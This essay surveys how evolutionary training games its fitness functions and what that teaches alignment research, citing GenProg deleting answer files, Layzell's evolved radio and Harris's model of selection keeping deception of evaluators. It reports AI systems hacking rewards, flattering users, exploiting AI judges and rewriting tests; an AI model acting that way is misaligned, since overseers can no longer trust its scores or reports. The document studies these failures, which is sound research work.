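# How evolutionary training of AI fails, and what the failures teach alignment research

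## How evolutionary training works and what can go wrong in it

Evolutionary training is a family of methods, modeled on biological evolution, for improving computer programs, neural networks and other designs. A researcher starts with a population of candidates, scores each one, discards the worst, replaces them with altered copies of the best, and repeats this for as many generations as the budget allows. Nobody needs to know beforehand what a good solution looks like, as long as a person or a program can distinguish a better candidate from a worse one.

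The hard part of evolutionary training is telling better candidates from worse ones. A scoring program measures something specific, such as distance travelled or tests passed, which is seldom exactly what its author wanted. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, face the same problem. Evolution is convenient for studying it because the whole procedure fits in a few lines and the mathematics of selection is old and well understood.

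### The loop, step by step

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a researcher who wants a stable gait for a legged robot. Suppose the population is a hundred controllers, each a list of numbers that sets how the legs move. The numbers start out random, and nearly all the robots fall over immediately. The researcher runs each controller in a simulator and scores it by how far the robot gets before it falls. The rule that turns a candidate's behaviour into a score is the *fitness function*, and whatever applies the rule is the *evaluator*, which here is a simulator but can also be a human judge or another AI model. In the selection step, the researcher makes ten copies of each of, say, the ten best controllers and discards the other ninety. Each copy has its parent's numbers plus a little random noise, which supplies new variation.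 Most of the altered copies walk worse than their parent, but a few walk further, and the next generation descends from those.

*Selection pressure* is how strongly a higher score raises a candidate's chance of leaving copies. The researcher sets it. The pressure is very high if only the best controller reproduces, and mild if the whole top half does.

Some experiments have no explicit fitness function. In one kind, which Lehman and colleagues liken to natural selection, small self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time, and only those that copy themselves persist. Researchers use these systems mostly to study evolution itself.

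A candidate can be almost anything that a computer can copy, alter and score. Researchers have evolved programs, electronic circuits, the weights of neural networks (the numbers that training normally adjusts), prompts for language models, and whole agents, each consisting of a model and its tools, memory and working routine.

For most of the field's history, the variation was random, such as flipping a bit or swapping one branch of a program for a random one. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) proposed letting a language model make the edits instead. They reasoned that a model trained on code, including records of successive changes to code, can approximate the changes a human programmer would try. Their system produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that build walking robots in a simulated world absent from the model's original training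 data.

*From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum, 2026) shows that a language model can take over variation with little other change to the loop. The basic loop varies the current candidate, scores the result, and accepts or rejects it, and the model does only the first step. The prompt for each call can contain bare scores, the parent's code, or a written diagnosis of why the search has stalled, and this choice affects what kind of children the model tends to write. Some of its output will not run, so a checker has to repair or discard that output before scoring.

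Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves programs using a language model instead of random edits. The model receives some of the better programs in the population and writes modified versions. A fixed piece of code, usually supplied by the user, then runs each version and returns a number (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). A model call takes vastly more compute than a random edit, but the search can often get by with thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

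### Gradient descent and reinforcement learning

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This requires an error that varies smoothly with the weights. Evolution needs only a score, so it also works on circuits, program text and prompts, where there is no gradient to compute.

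In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives rewards, and an update (usually a gradient step) makes the rewarded actions more likely. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that traditional reinforcement learning gives a reward at each time step, whereas a fitness function gives a single score for a candidate's whole trial. The boundary is not sharp, because evolution strategies use a population to do what other methods do with gradients. They perturb a network's weights at random and move the weights towards the perturbations that scored best.

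Evolving programs with a language model also leaves the model unchanged. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, which improves the programs without updating the model that writes them, with methods that adapt a model's weights to the problem at hand.

### How the score can rise while the value falls

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Lehman uses an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot cleans an office. The designer wants a clean office, and a convenient proxy is the number of messes the robot clears up. The robot can raise that number by making new messes and clearing them up. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the score or its surroundings, without doing the intended task. Reward hacking also occurs outside evolutionary training. *Reward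 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys it in language models trained by reinforcement learning, where it appears as padded answers, flattery of the user and invented reasoning.

A short piece of mathematics shows how selection can lower the thing the designer cares about even when every part of the loop works. It comes from George Price, who published it around 1970, and the derivation in Frank's *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) takes only a few lines. Choose any measurable trait of the candidates and call its value z. Let w be the number of offspring that a candidate leaves. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, then

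change in average z = covariance of w and z ÷ average w

The covariance is positive when candidates with a high z tend to leave more offspring than average, and negative when they tend to leave fewer. (Biologists call w the fitness. In computing, "fitness" usually means the score. The two agree whenever the number of offspring is proportional to the score, as in the example here.)

Let z be a candidate's true value to the designer, and suppose that in a population of four, the proxy happens to be negatively correlated with z.

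| Candidate | Score and number of offspring | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

The average number of offspring is 1 and the average true value is 2. The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, or (0×3 + 1×2 + 1×2 + 2×1) ÷ 4 − 1×2 = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Dividing by the average number of offspring, 1, leaves −0.5, so the average true value should fall from 2 to 1.5. This matches the next generation, which has one copy of B, one of C and two of D, with true values of 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.5.

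Selection worked as designed. If z is the score itself, the covariance becomes the variance of the scores, here 0.5, so the average score rises from 1 to 1.5. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the general result, known as Fisher's fundamental theorem, that without mutation, average fitness never falls. A researcher who plotted only the score would see a 50 per cent improvement in one generation. Under stronger selection, the true value falls faster. If D alone reproduces and fills all four places, the average true value drops to 1 in a single generation.

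The full Price equation has a second term for changes between parent and child, including mutation. Random mutation usually lowers the average score, and when there is enough of it, the highest scorers may not win. Harris describes how a population can settle on a broad, low plateau of fitness, where mutated offspring still do fairly well, instead of a tall, narrow peak, where most offspring are much less fit than their parents. When a program designs its own successors, the changes from parent to child may be very large, and in Harris's model average fitness is not guaranteed to rise without further assumptions.

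Critics have called the equation a tautology, and Frank, who defends it, used the word first. He means that it re-expresses the total change in a form that separates selection from the rest. The equation does not contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds, and it does not show what causes what. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes that the trait might cause the high fitness, the fitness might cause the trait, or some third factor might cause both. A positive covariance between score and value in generation ten therefore describes only that generation. By generation one thousand the population consists of different candidates, so researchers have to measure the covariance again.

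### Four questions for any evolutionary run

The equation suggests four things to check when a run goes wrong or seems to go right: whether the score still tracks the aim, whether there is variation left to select from, whether the conditions during selection match those during use, and whether candidates can influence the evaluator.

Wang and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a high proxy reward goes along with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then drives the model towards unusual outputs that the evaluator was never built to judge. How bad this gets depends on the error in the proxy. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* analyses a toy model in which the proxy equals the true value plus an independent error. In this model, hard selection on the proxy goes wrong if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, meaning roughly that enormous errors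 are much more common than enormous true values. If the error is light-tailed enough, the problem does not arise. A reviewer of that analysis found the independence assumption implausible, since the usual worry is a proxy that behaves differently in different domains. The cleaning robot example seems to support the reviewer's objection, because the error there is a strategy that a search can find and improve rather than random noise.

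Variation matters because the covariance is zero when all candidates are alike. If the example of the four candidates continues, copies of D take over, and there are then no differences left to select between. A, the best candidate by true value, left no offspring in the first round, so correcting the fitness function after D has taken over would bring A back only if a lucky mutation recreated it. This reduction of a population to near-copies is called *diversity loss*. Quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour, exists partly to prevent it.

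Language models may make diversity loss more likely. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so selection played no part. In 87 per cent of the chains, more than 93 per cent of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared, and most of the remaining novelty came from swapping "left" for "right" inside the same template. Conventional random mutation showed no comparable convergence. The programs were written in a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, so the figures may not carry over to larger codebases, but the effect held across prompts and model families. Consistent with this, Georgiev and colleagues found that a run using only the strongest models sometimes did worse than one that occasionally used cheaper models. They suspect that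 the weaker models' odd suggestions added useful variance.

A candidate's number of offspring depends on how it behaves in the evaluator's setting, but its value depends on how it behaves elsewhere. A gait that exploits the exact friction of a simulator can score highly there and be useless on a real floor. Lehman notes that researchers in evolutionary robotics do not always test evolved behaviour outside the situations it evolved in, and in those cases the training set doubles as the test set. The usual remedy is a *held-out test*, one that played no part in selection. Testing in new situations with the same fitness function will expose a candidate that memorised its training conditions, but not one that exploits a flaw in the fitness function itself. For example, a robot rewarded for clearing up messes may make messes in order to clear them up, and it will still pass when tested in new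 offices.

Finally, a candidate may raise its score by manipulating the people or programs that score it. Harris models a population of AI systems whose fitness is the sum of two independent parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the human evaluators. The model assumes that total fitness has an upper bound and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a permanent copy of itself, so good designs never disappear. Harris proves that average capability and average deception then both converge to the highest levels the population can reach. Selection keeps the deception because it raises fitness, even if nobody intends it. Independence and simple addition are strong assumptions, and in reality a deceptive system might become easier to catch as it grows more elaborate. Harris provisionally advises basing reproduction on automatic, objective tests, which would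 remove the reward for fooling people, though other reward hacking would remain. Models can manipulate automatic evaluators too. Wang and colleagues list cases in which models exploit an AI judge's blind spots or rewrite the tests meant to check their code.

### Why use evolution for alignment

Evolutionary training is attractive partly because biological evolution has already produced animals that cooperate and humans with empathy and moral instincts. Lehman suggests that evolution has, in some abstract sense, solved many of the problems that AI safety researchers face. Some proposals would select AI systems directly for cooperative or human values. Lehman also has a more modest idea, which is to evolve tests that expose many different situations in which a trained model fails, including weaknesses its developers had not thought of.

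Another advantage of evolved text is that people can read it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, evolved prompts in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and the reward favoured agreement whenever the user was trusting. A second language model read transcripts and rewards and rewrote the prompt, and rewrites that scored better joined the pool of possible parents. The proxy reward rose, while the true reward generally fell. But the evolved prompts that produced frequent hacking often described the exploit in plain words, and did so more consistently than the written reasoning of models trained on the same rewards by reinforcement learning. When another model deleted those instructions, hacking fell and true reward rose. Conditions in the study favoured these results,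 because in most runs the rewriting model was told to look for exploits, the exploits were simple enough for a model to carry out without writing down its reasoning, and the model that deleted instructions was told which exploit to remove.

The hacking prompts in this experiment failed to solve their tasks, but they were a fairly good record of what was wrong with the reward. Biddulph and Carroll recommend evolving prompts for that purpose, to find the loopholes in a training environment that reinforcement learning might otherwise encode in billions of unreadable weights. Researchers in evolutionary computation have tended to throw such results away. Lehman explains that the results can look like the experimenter's own mistake, something to patch before the real experiment starts, so they often go unreported, and nobody has a good count of how often.

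## Simulated creatures and programs that scored well without doing the task

Most of what is publicly known about these discarded results comes from one collection, which Lehman and colleagues posted as a preprint in 2018 and published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. The organisers used digital evolution mailing lists to ask for stories of experiments that had surprised the people running them. They received 90 and chose 32. Everyone behind a chosen story became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand. Before then, researchers had mostly shared these stories in talks and lab conversations.

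Lehman and colleagues give several reasons why so few of these cases had been published. Many scientists regard surprise as too subjective to report. The odd results were usually irrelevant to the research question or got in the way of answering it. Papers also conventionally present the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, and reviewers often enforce this. A newcomer who reads only the published papers could easily conclude that fitness functions work the first time.

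### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims described creatures he had evolved in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Each had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that applied forces at the joints, and both the body and the network could mutate. Sims wanted the creatures to find ways of moving over land, with limbs or by wriggling like snakes. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds.

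The creatures grew tall and rigid, and they fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further. If a uniform tower ten metres tall topples without slipping at the base, its centre ends up five metres to one side, an average speed of half a metre per second over ten seconds. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much. Each mutation that added height could therefore raise the score slightly, whereas walking scores little until several joints move in a coordinated way.

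Sims fixed the experiment by first running each simulation without muscle forces or friction until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so tall bodies collapsed before scoring began. Later populations crawled, hopped and shuffled. In another experiment, where pairs of creatures competed for a cube, he made taller creatures start further away so that they could not win by falling onto it.

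### The program that deleted the answers

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software. The user supplies the faulty program and a set of tests. GenProg makes altered versions of the program, mostly by deleting, copying and rearranging its existing code. It tends to build the next generation from the versions that pass more tests.

In one series of experiments, candidate programs scored better the closer their output came to the correct outputs, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read the code and found that these programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files when it ran. The test code gave a perfect score when the files were missing, so that candidate and its peers all received one.

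When one candidate deleted the files, it raised the scores of the others in the population. A researcher can normally find out why a program won by reading its code, but here a winner's code might contain no deletion, since it only had to run after the files were gone. Once all candidates have the same score, selection can't favor a working repair over a broken one, or the candidate that deleted the files over its peers. Even if that candidate's line dies out, the scores will stay wrong until somebody restores the files.

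Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, gives a slightly different account in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, in which the candidate deleted the trusted output and also printed nothing itself. That suggests the test compared one absent or empty file with another, in which case another candidate that still printed something might not have shared the perfect score. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010) do not mention the deletion in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, the technical paper that Lehman and colleagues cite for the episode. They report only that they ran candidates inside a virtual machine to protect the host computer, and that they dropped two programs from the study because the testing set-up did not sufficiently isolate badly behaved variants.

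Lehman and colleagues do not say exactly how the problem was solved, but they write that in all the GenProg cases, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually produced properly fixed programs. A virtual machine shared by the candidates would have protected the host but not the other candidates' scores. To protect the scores, each candidate would need a fresh copy of the test files, with the originals out of its reach.

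### The robot that walked on its elbows

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), they describe evolving a large collection of different gaits in simulation beforehand. A robot with a broken leg could then try gaits from the collection until it found one that still worked, which took less than two minutes.

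To build the collection they used MAP-Elites, a form of quality-diversity search. It classified each gait by six numbers, the share of time that each foot spent on the ground, and kept the fastest gait it found for every combination. One combination had all six feet at zero per cent. The team assumed that this slot would stay empty, since a robot can hardly walk without putting a foot down. When the search filled it, they watched a video and saw the robot flip onto its back and walk on its elbows with its feet in the air. (The measurements skipped the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position did not count against it.)

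This result needed no repair, because the team wanted fast gaits of every kind for a robot whose feet might not work. The behaviour also appears without evolution. In *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020), a standard reinforcement learning method quite often produced a six-legged robot that tipped over and walked upside down. The researchers connect this with the shape of the model's legs, whose lower segments extend above the knee joints. They regard the gait as a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve although better ones exist elsewhere. The same behaviour can therefore be useful when the goal is variety but a problem when the goal is distance.

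### Flaws in the score, flaws in the simulator and valid solutions

Sims's falling creatures exploited a flaw in the score. A real tower would fall in the same way, so a more accurate simulator would not have changed the result. His swimming creatures, however, exploited errors in the simulator. It computed their motion in small time steps, using a simple method whose errors built up when parts moved fast, and creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained speed that real physics would not have given them. Swimming speed was a reasonable thing to reward, so Sims had to fix the simulated physics instead of the score.

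Robert Feldt found a similar flaw in 1997 while evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The score favoured low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, which made him suspicious. The evolved controllers applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

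A score that looks too good is a warning, but it does not prove that anything is wrong. Babak Hodjat once evolved a set of rules for forwarding a chosen input signal, and the result seemed to have too few rules to do the job. His team suspected a scoring mistake, but when they tested the rules on every possible input, the output was always correct. The rules relied on the order in which the underlying software evaluated them, so some of the necessary logic did not have to be written down.

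Scores can also look ordinary when something has gone wrong. University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes a student whose evolved robots improved and then levelled off at a higher score, as hoped. The student's supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot. The robot had exploited a bug in the physics simulation to fly away.

The case of the deleted files is harder to classify, but it seems closer to Feldt's overflowing number than to Sims's towers. Lehman and colleagues place it among the badly specified fitness functions. However, comparing a program's output with the right answer is a sensible way to score it, and the fault was in how the code handled the comparison when there was nothing to compare.

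### Are these only bugs?

A programmer might call all this ordinary debugging, in which someone wrote a careless test or a sloppy simulator, noticed the mistake, and fixed it. Weimer's slide about the deleted files includes the phrase "Garbage In, Garbage Out". In one of GenProg's earliest trials, a web server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. GenProg closed the hole by removing POST requests altogether, since none of the five tests of normal behaviour used them. Weimer reports that GenProg produced a high-quality repair when given a sixth test.

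Some alignment researchers have a related reservation. One commenter on *Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms*, a LessWrong forum post about the collection, welcomed the examples but noted that many involve poorly chosen proxies that don't match the aim even in typical cases. A score that works well in typical cases and fails only under hard optimisation is a different and probably more worrying problem, and we learn little about that problem from a test suite that never uses a feature.

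These were bugs, as the objection says. But a bug may go unnoticed for years when hardly anyone triggers it, whereas selection multiplies any candidate that raises its score by triggering one. A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution strategies to train a network to play the Atari game Q*bert. The network found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and added points without end, which raised the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers had not known of the bug, although people had been playing the game for decades.

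Fixing one flaw also often exposed another. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jump, so he scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that stood still. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground, which a motionless tower cannot raise. Some creatures then scored almost ten times better than before. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, they kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot, whose height was now the score, swung up as the body turned over.

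William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to rule this out, but the next run found arrangements with excellent energies that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Charles Ofria also needed more than one repair to stop digital organisms from getting round a test.

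These sequences sometimes end. Sims got creatures that walked, and GenProg's developers got working repairs in the cases they described. But the researchers could not tell in advance how many rounds they would need, or tell from the score alone that they had reached the last one.

Some of these systems have practical uses. GenProg worked on widely used open-source programs, and Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns customers that AlphaEvolve may raise one part of a combined score and ignore the rest.

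### From anecdotes to a count

The 32 stories cannot show how often this happens. People volunteered them because they were striking, the organisers selected what they called a "greatest hits" collection, and the call for surprises excluded uneventful runs in which the fitness function worked as expected. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, but decades of experiments could produce 90 submissions whether failure was common or rare. They suggest surveying researchers to find out. The stories also cannot show whether evolution exploits flaws more readily than other training methods do, because there is no comparison group.

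*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined a study in which GenProg had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in real programs. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches gave correct outputs even on the tests that had been used to accept them. Some of those tests checked only whether the program exited with a success code, not what it printed. Qi and colleagues judged that GenProg had correctly repaired 2 of the 105 defects. Of the 110 patches that did give correct outputs on the tests, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program's functionality.

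Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that caught each bad patch, and reran GenProg on the defects where it had failed. It produced no patches. The stronger tests blocked false repairs but did not help GenProg find correct ones, which is less encouraging than Weimer's story of the sixth test. Qi and colleagues suggest that the right repairs may have been impossible with the kinds of edits GenProg could make, or that the search may have had too little to guide it. Most of the programs initially failed only one test, which a candidate either passed or failed, so selection had no partial progress to act on.

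GenProg's developers defend some of the deletions. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) accept that tests describe only part of what a program should do, but they argue that a patch's value depends on its use. In one of their experiments, a patch closed a serious security hole in a web server but also disabled the replacement of single characters in text. When they replayed past requests, the share of responses that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An operator who was under attack and had no programmer available might welcome that patch. Le Goues and colleagues also consider it too strict to require that a patch match the human developer's fix. But Qi and colleagues did not rely on that standard alone. They had a failing test case for every patch they called incorrect, and some of the patches introduced new security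 holes.

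## Circuits and controllers that worked only where they evolved

Sims's swimming creatures gained speed from errors in a simulator. Researchers can avoid such errors by scoring candidates on real hardware, and in the 1990s engineers at the University of Sussex began evolving electronic circuits this way. However, such a circuit can come to depend on anything physically present during the tests, including other equipment in the room.

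### The oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the frequency with a capacitor, which releases its charge at a known rate. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted a circuit without any. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes his "evolvable motherboard", a grid of electronic switches that could connect ten transistors in a huge number of ways. A computer set the switches for each candidate circuit, waited 5 milliseconds, and then took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds, one every 100 microseconds.

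The score had three parts:

score = amplitude + k × steadiness × closeness to 25 kHz

Amplitude is the average strength of the output, and k is a constant. Steadiness is the lowest frequency reading divided by the highest, so a perfectly regular signal gets 1. Closeness is greatest when the average frequency equals the target. Layzell had found in preliminary runs that a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so rewarding only oscillation left selection with nothing to act on at the start. He therefore rewarded amplitude even when the output was noise.

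Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were radio receivers that used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from computers in the laboratory.

The amplitude term made this possible because it favoured amplifiers before anything oscillated. The radio signals then also earned credit for frequency, since they were steady enough over 2 milliseconds, the time a 25 kHz signal takes to complete 50 cycles. A longer window would probably have caught signals that fluctuated, but not a steady broadcast, because the score did not depend on where the signal came from. Layzell gave circuits only the amplitude credit below 60 Hz so that hum from the 50 Hz mains supply could not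 pass for oscillation, but this rule did not cover interference from the computers.

Bird and Layzell do not report moving a receiver to another room. With no computers nearby, the circuit would probably have had no suitable signal to amplify and would have lost most of its score. Near different computers, it would probably have amplified whatever they emitted.

Even some of the real oscillators depended on their surroundings. A few stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, although they worked again after the computer reset the switches. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that Layzell used to observe them, because it gave current a path to earth. Replacing the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

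*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from across machine learning, retells the radio story and concludes that if a system can achieve its goal by reaching outside its intended sandbox, it will. Layzell's experiment supports the weaker claim that evolution sometimes takes an available shortcut, since half of the runs produced real oscillators with the same board and the same score.

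### A chip that distinguished two tones

The receivers exploited a flaw in the score, but a circuit can also do its task properly and still fail elsewhere. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of simple logic cells that a computer can reconfigure. Adrian Thompson used a corner of the chip measuring 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and at 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, and each cell responded within a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the cycles the circuit had to tell apart.

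Circuits scored higher the more their average output voltage differed between the two tones. Thompson ran a population of 50 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no visible delay.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze them at constant values and checked whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the 100 had to stay active, and some of those had no connected path to the output. He suggested that the cells without such a path affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The manufacturer had designed the cells for digital logic, but the evolved circuit used them as analogue components, whose exact delays depend on the individual chip and its temperature.

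During evolution, the chip's temperature ranged from about 26°C to 36°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output flickered for one of the two tones. He thought it unreasonable to expect more from a circuit that had not evolved at those temperatures.

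When Thompson loaded the best circuit onto a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. But another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. Although the population had long since converged on close relatives, the small differences between them were enough for selection to adapt the circuits to the new region. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

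The loss can be much larger on newer chips. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded a hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of one model. It ran at 9.4 to 9.9 million cycles a second, a spread of about 6 per cent. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. Two gave no output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output died. The comparison is rough because they tested only one evolved circuit, and its design differed from the hand-made one. But ordinary variation between chips seems to have been small enough for a conventional design to tolerate.

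### A Doom player evolved inside a model of the game

Researchers who evolve a controller in simulation need it to work outside the simulation. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player must survive. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained neural networks on the recordings to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. They then used these networks in place of the game to train a small controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers, using a form of evolution strategies and scoring the controller by survival time.

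In early experiments, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing during some simulated games. If a fireball began to form, these movements made it disappear, which doesn't happen in the real game. The model had learned only from random play, so its predictions could be badly wrong in situations that random play seldom reached, and selection favoured controllers that went there. The controller also received the model's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

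They made the errors harder to exploit by adding randomness. The model predicted a range of possible next moments, and a setting called temperature controlled how widely the program sampled from that range. For each temperature, they evolved a controller in the model, then tested it in 100 games of the real Doom. The scores are average survival times in game steps, with a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
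|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play in the real game averaged 210 steps, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller scored higher in the game than in the model, comfortably passing the 750 steps that counted as solving the task. More randomness made the model too hard to learn from, although the controller trained at the highest temperature was more consistent from game to game.

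At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model failed to fire whatever the controller did, so the controller had no need to suppress the fireballs and no reason to learn to dodge them. The worst scores may therefore not have come from the trick of suppressing fireballs. A researcher who saw only the score in the model could not have told whether a controller played skillfully, suppressed the fireballs, or never met any.

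### Remedies and their costs

Roboticists call the difference between a simulated and a real environment the *reality gap*. One remedy is to vary the conditions during evolution. Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on how well it worked under all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so evolution would take no longer, but the plan needed more equipment and still could not cover every combination of conditions. The resulting circuits might also lose some of the efficiency that made unconventional circuits attractive. Bird and Layzell note that animals likewise tend to specialise where conditions are stable.

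Variation helps only with the conditions that a researcher thinks to vary. Ten chips tested at ten temperatures in Layzell's laboratory could all have picked up signals from the same computers. Variation also doesn't prepare a candidate for a change in what people reward after training.

With noise, a researcher does not have to identify each error in the simulator, but it is hard to choose how much to add. If Ha and Schmidhuber had relied on scores in the model, they would have chosen the lowest temperature, which produced the worst player in the real game. They could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by playing the real game. Those games were then no longer a strict held-out test, so the winning average of 1,092 may be slightly too high.

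Testing in the real world gives the most direct evidence but is usually slow. Each of Thompson's evaluations took five seconds, which accounted for most of the two to three weeks his experiment ran. Faster equipment helps with circuits, though it can't speed up a walking robot in the same way. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes evolving Thompson's tone discriminator again on a modern chip, with over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier approaches allowed.

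One compromise is to do most of the evolution in simulation and guide it with a limited number of real trials. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux proposed selecting robot controllers for both their performance in simulation and how well they transfer to reality. They had observed that the most efficient solutions in simulation often exploit its simplifications. This approach may lower the simulated score, and if only a few candidates get real trials, researchers have to estimate how well the rest would transfer. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest repeatedly running the current controller in the real game, using the new recordings to improve the model, and continuing evolution in the improved model. Each round should correct errors that the last controller exploited, but it requires more real play, and the next controller may exploit other errors.

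### Recent evidence

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, concludes that careful design of the simulator, sensors and control system can reduce the gap between simulation and reality to a reasonable size, and that further methods can overcome what remains. Its examples include drones that learned to fly with the help of simulation and then beat human champions in races. The survey covers robot learning in general, so these successes do not show that evolved controllers transfer equally well.

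Two experiments from 2026 tested evolved controllers directly. In *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) started with two simulated robots that had evolved to find food and signal to each other in a two-dimensional world. He moved their controllers, without further training, into a three-dimensional simulator with friction and inertia. The robots had turned on the spot in the old world, but in an early version of the new one they kept moving forward as they turned and slid along the walls. Montes-Gonzalez corrected this and made two other adjustments to the software between the controllers and the simulated robots. Even then, one robot reached the food in 1 of 30 trials and the other never did.

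He suspected that the signal carried too little information in the new world, so he gave the receiving robot the direction of its partner. The receiver's path changed, and it did better in several trials, but it never reached the food. This suggests that the robot's main difficulty was steering under the new physics, which a better signal could not fix.

More evolution in the new setting seems to help. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved an earlier set of controllers for another 150 generations in the three-dimensional simulator. The two robots succeeded in about 50 and 71 per cent of trials. He also changed the scoring and other settings, so the improvement over the first experiment cannot be attributed to the extra generations alone. Switching off the signal made no detectable difference to either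 robot's success rate, though the signal did help robots that had got stuck. A good overall score in the three-dimensional simulator was therefore not evidence that the communication evolved in two dimensions still mattered much. Neither experiment tested the controllers on a physical robot.

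## Digital organisms that behaved differently under test

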